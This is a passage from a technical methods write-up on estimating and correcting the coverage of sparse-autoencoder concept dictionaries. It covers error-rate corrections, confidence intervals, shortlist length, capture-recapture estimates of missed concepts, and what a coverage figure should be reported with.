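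Meertens, Diks and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms*, calculated the size of this error for government statistics. At the error rates in the example, the direct estimate is wrong by three quarters of the difference between the two lists' true shares, which is 30 points here. Auditing more of the first list wouldn't reduce this error. But the paper cites a proof that the direct estimate always has the smaller average squared error when the audit is a random sample from the population being measured.

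The assumption that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one concept list to another is doubtful. A list of London boroughs has many closely related concepts, which lowers specificity, while drugs with several names tend to have lower sensitivity. The rates are more likely to carry over between two lists of the same kind, such as two sets of European cities, if both are searched in exactly the same way.

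Even when the rates carry over, the result can be very imprecise. If they came from 50 covered and 50 uncovered concepts, the variance formula from Edwards and colleagues gives a margin of about ±25 percentage points on the 20% estimate for the new list. Most of this comes from uncertainty in specificity. Dividing by $Se + Sp - 1$, which is 0.50 here, also doubles every error in the numerator.

Lee and colleagues compare the correction with using the same number of human labels on a random sample of the items themselves. Their formula implies that if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85 for the correction to have the smaller variance, no matter how many items the model judges. None of the seven judge models they tested on comparisons of chatbot answers was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark. If only 100 human checks are available,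 it's usually better to use them on the new list.

### When the correction breaks down

If $Se + Sp$ equals 1, the formula divides by zero. The search is then as likely to count an uncovered concept as a covered one, so the count contains no information about the true share.

The estimate can also be impossible. If the search had counted only 20% of the new list, the old rates would give a true share of −20%. With a specificity of 0.70, the search should count about 30% of a list even if the dictionary covers none of it. A much lower count therefore suggests that the specificity is wrong for this list, and changing the estimate to 0% would hide that problem.

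Rates based on very few labels often cause this. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the correction gave usable figures for Amazon products. For a film catalogue, however, the specificity came from only three titles, and three of the four corrected figures were below zero. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The corrected figure was 2.4%, and its standard error was large, at 3.7 percentage points, largely because the specificity came from only 32 people.

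*Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a judge model checking the work of AI agents that handle transactions flagged no defects in a batch where people confirmed 23. No correction can recover a true rate from a count of zero. For other batches, the paper could give only a rough correction because its sensitivity figure was for types of defect, while the observed rate was for turns of conversation. A coverage count has the same problem if the sensitivity figure used is how often a reading model accepts a correct description. That figure might be 95%, but the actual sensitivity will be much lower if many correct descriptions never reach the model's shortlist, or if the explainer never wrote them.

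The margins above also assume that errors on different concepts are independent. But a single latent described as "names of chemical elements" could be wrongly matched to twenty elements at once, and the audit's result would then depend heavily on whether its sample included them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles a similar problem in studying whether reviewers of scientific papers make similar points, since points about the same paper are related. It estimated the uncertainty by redrawing whole papers at random 10,000 times and recalculating the corrected figure each time. It also redrew the sensitivity (61 of 70) and specificity (91 of 94). For a concept list, one could redraw whole families of concepts, or groups that share a matched latent.

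For independent concepts, Lee and colleagues provide an interval that adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data behind each error rate. This works better with small samples. Rogan and Gladen's original interval is known to perform poorly, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*.

### Changing the length of the shortlist

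The error rates apply only to the search that the audit tested. Lengthening the shortlist, for instance, gives the reading model more chances to accept a wrong description. If it accepts each wrong description with probability $e$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false match for an uncovered concept with $k$ candidates is

$$1 - (1 - e)^k$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $e$ is 2%. With five candidates, the chance of a false match is 10%, and with twenty it is 33%. Going from five to twenty therefore lowers specificity from 0.90 to 0.67 and raises the number of wrongly credited concepts among 80 uncovered ones from about 8 to about 27. To keep the chance at 10% with twenty candidates, the reading model could accept only 0.5% of wrong descriptions.

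The real increase is probably smaller, because an embedding search lists the most similar descriptions first, so those in places 6 to 20 should be easier to reject. A longer shortlist also raises sensitivity, because it includes some correct descriptions that a short one misses. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on both effects, and the quickest way to find out is to run the new search on the concepts the audit has already tested.

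The audit is also more likely to pass at least one latent by luck if it tests twenty latents for a supposedly absent concept instead of five. Using a second set of texts to retest any latent that passes removes most of these errors.

### Estimating misses from two searches

Comparing the results of two searches can show roughly how many covered concepts both missed, without a separate search for latents. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They tag the animals they catch, release them, and count how many in a second catch have tags. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) mentions that people have also used it to estimate the number of faults in software and articles on a topic.

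Suppose, in another invented example, that a string search finds 60 concepts and an embedding search finds 90, and tests on new text confirm all of them. The searches share 50 concepts. The string search therefore found 50 of the embedding search's 90, or 56%. If it found the same share of all covered concepts, the total is

$$N \approx \frac{60 \times 90}{50} = 108$$

The searches found 100 different concepts between them, so the estimate implies that both missed about 8.

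The tests on new text have to come first, because false matches inflate the estimate. If each search had also returned 10 false matches that the other didn't, the totals would be 70 and 100 with the same 50 shared, and the estimate would rise to 140.

A more serious problem is that both searches read the same descriptions. If the explainer described 30 latents by their spelling or context without mentioning the concept, neither search can find them. The estimate would still be 108, but the dictionary would cover about 138 concepts. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes the same problem with hospital records, where the doctors who code a diagnosis are often the ones who report the case to other registers. If a case found in one source is more likely to be in the other, the estimate is too low. The review recommends at least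 three sources, since two are not enough to test whether they depend on each other.

Replacing one of the searches with the prompt method would improve a coverage count because the prompt method doesn't rely on descriptions to choose its candidates. Some dependence would probably remain, since rare concepts may be hard to find by either method, so the result is best read as a minimum. The result also becomes unstable if the overlap is small. *Capture-recapture method for assessing publication bias* describes this as a critical limitation of using capture-recapture to judge how complete a literature search is.

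### What to report

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the count and to see how far its errors could have changed the result. A published coverage figure should come with:

- The full concept list, with a definition of each entry and an account of how the researchers chose it.
- The SAE and the explainer, including the model and layer, the number of latents with descriptions, the explainer's prompt, and the text that supplied the activating examples.
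- The search method, with any strings, embedding model, similarity threshold, shortlist length and reading model.
- The exact match rule and a few borderline cases. For tests on labelled data, the equivalent is the cut-off. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* states that a latent aligns with a class at an AUROC of 0.65 or more, counts latents that are inactive on the class as well, and explains that the cut-off is a compromise because the labels contain errors.
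- The number of raters, whether they were people or models, each rater's coverage count, and their agreement.
- The audit's pass standard, the number of concepts it tested in each group, how many the dictionary covered, and the corrected share with its margin. For the invented list of 200, this would be 40 of 50 counted concepts and 15 of 50 uncounted ones, for a corrected coverage of 60%, give or take 6 points.
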